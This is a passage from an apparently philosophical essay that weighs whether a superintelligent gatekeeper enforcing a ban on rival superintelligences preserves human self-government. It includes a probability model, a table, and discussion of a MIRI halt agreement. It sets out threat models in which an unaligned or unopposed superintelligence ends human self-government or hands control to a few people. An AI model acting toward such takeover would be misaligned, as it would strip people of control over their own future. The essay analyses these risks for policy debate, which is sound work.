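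Collective authorship depends on who decided. A ban that people chose together would be one of the most important decisions they had ever made for themselves, but a few engineers who imposed it by switching on a gatekeeper would take that decision away from everyone else. Engineers who built the first superintelligence for some other purpose would do the same, since they might end any future in which humans remain in charge.

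### The argument from the alternative

Supporters of an enforcer can admit that people would lose some self-government under it, but argue that they would lose all of it to a rival superintelligence. If the rival killed everyone, nobody would have any options, liberties or laws left. If it put one person in permanent control of the world, nearly everyone would lose most of theirs.

Berlin allows this kind of argument, since he thinks we must sometimes limit some people's freedom to secure the freedom of others. But he warns against pretending that a sacrifice is something else. People who give up freedom for safety may be right to do so, but they have less freedom. The argument shows that an enforcer is good for self-government only if people would otherwise lose more of it.

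How much self-government people could reasonably give up depends on the risks. Suppose there is a chance *p* that a rival ends self-government if nobody enforces a ban. With an enforcer, there is still a chance *q* that self-government ends, because a rival gets through or the enforcer goes wrong. Suppose also that even a successful enforcer costs people a share *s* of their self-government. On average, people keep 1 − *p* of their self-government without the enforcer and (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*) with it. The enforcer is the better choice if *s* is less than 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). The table gives the largest loss worth accepting.

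| Chance that a rival ends self-government without an enforcer | If the chance with an enforcer is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | none | none |
| 50% | 49% | 44% | 29% |
| 90% | 90% | 89% | 86% |

People who think disaster is very likely can justify almost any enforcer this way, but people who put the risk at 10% can justify only a mild and very reliable one. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act, but their argument is about survival rather than self-government. Someone might reasonably give up far more than 9% of their self-government to avoid a 10% chance of death.

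The calculation also treats self-government as a matter of degree. Pettit thinks being a free person is more like a status, which people have once they are secure enough from domination. If living under a gatekeeper takes that status away completely, then *s* is 100%, and the argument can't justify the gatekeeper in terms of self-government at any level of risk, though it could still justify the gatekeeper as a way to stay alive.

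A gatekeeper would also be an unopposed superintelligence, so people who expect an unopposed rival to end self-government should worry about the gatekeeper too, unless they are confident that its builders gave it the right goal. If the builders know no more about alignment than anyone else, *q* may be nearly as large as *p*. The MIRI agreement avoids this problem, though it could fail to stop someone else from building a superintelligence.

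Some rivals wouldn't end self-government. A hospital consortium's superintelligence, for example, might cure cancer and leave politics alone. The argument can still hold, because *p* is a probability and the enforcer may not be able to tell a harmless rival from a dangerous one. But *p* must then be lower than the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues use a version of the argument to answer the charge that their agreement would enable authoritarianism. They concede that governments could abuse the agreement's powers over chips and researchers, but they think the present course is far more dangerous. On that course, a private company, perhaps working with a government, would probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If the superintelligence obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology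 in the world. A halt would give everyone else time to set up institutions that could prevent this.

They add that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest that countries share control of any new powers the agreement gives governments, define those powers narrowly and make their use public.

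The comparison with the present course is persuasive only if someone would otherwise build a superintelligence that obeys its makers. Almost any regime would give people more say than the resulting dictatorship of ten, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone is on course to build such a system. If they are right, a disaster in which no human controls the superintelligence is more likely than a dictatorship, and avoiding a dictatorship is a smaller part of the case for their agreement.

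The reply doesn't show that people living under the agreement would govern themselves. The American powers it cites are precedents for having such powers but not for keeping them under control, and the NSA's telephone-records programme ran for years without most citizens knowing about it. Shared control would help the United States and China restrain each other abroad, but it would do little for a researcher whose own government was already authoritarian and who would now have to explain her work to officials with an international mandate to ask about it.

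The argument also doesn't favour one enforcer over another that would work equally well. If inspecting chips and a small field of research would keep the risk low, the danger of a rival can't justify tagging everyone or editing people's memories. Anyone who wants those measures would first have to show that the inspections would fail.
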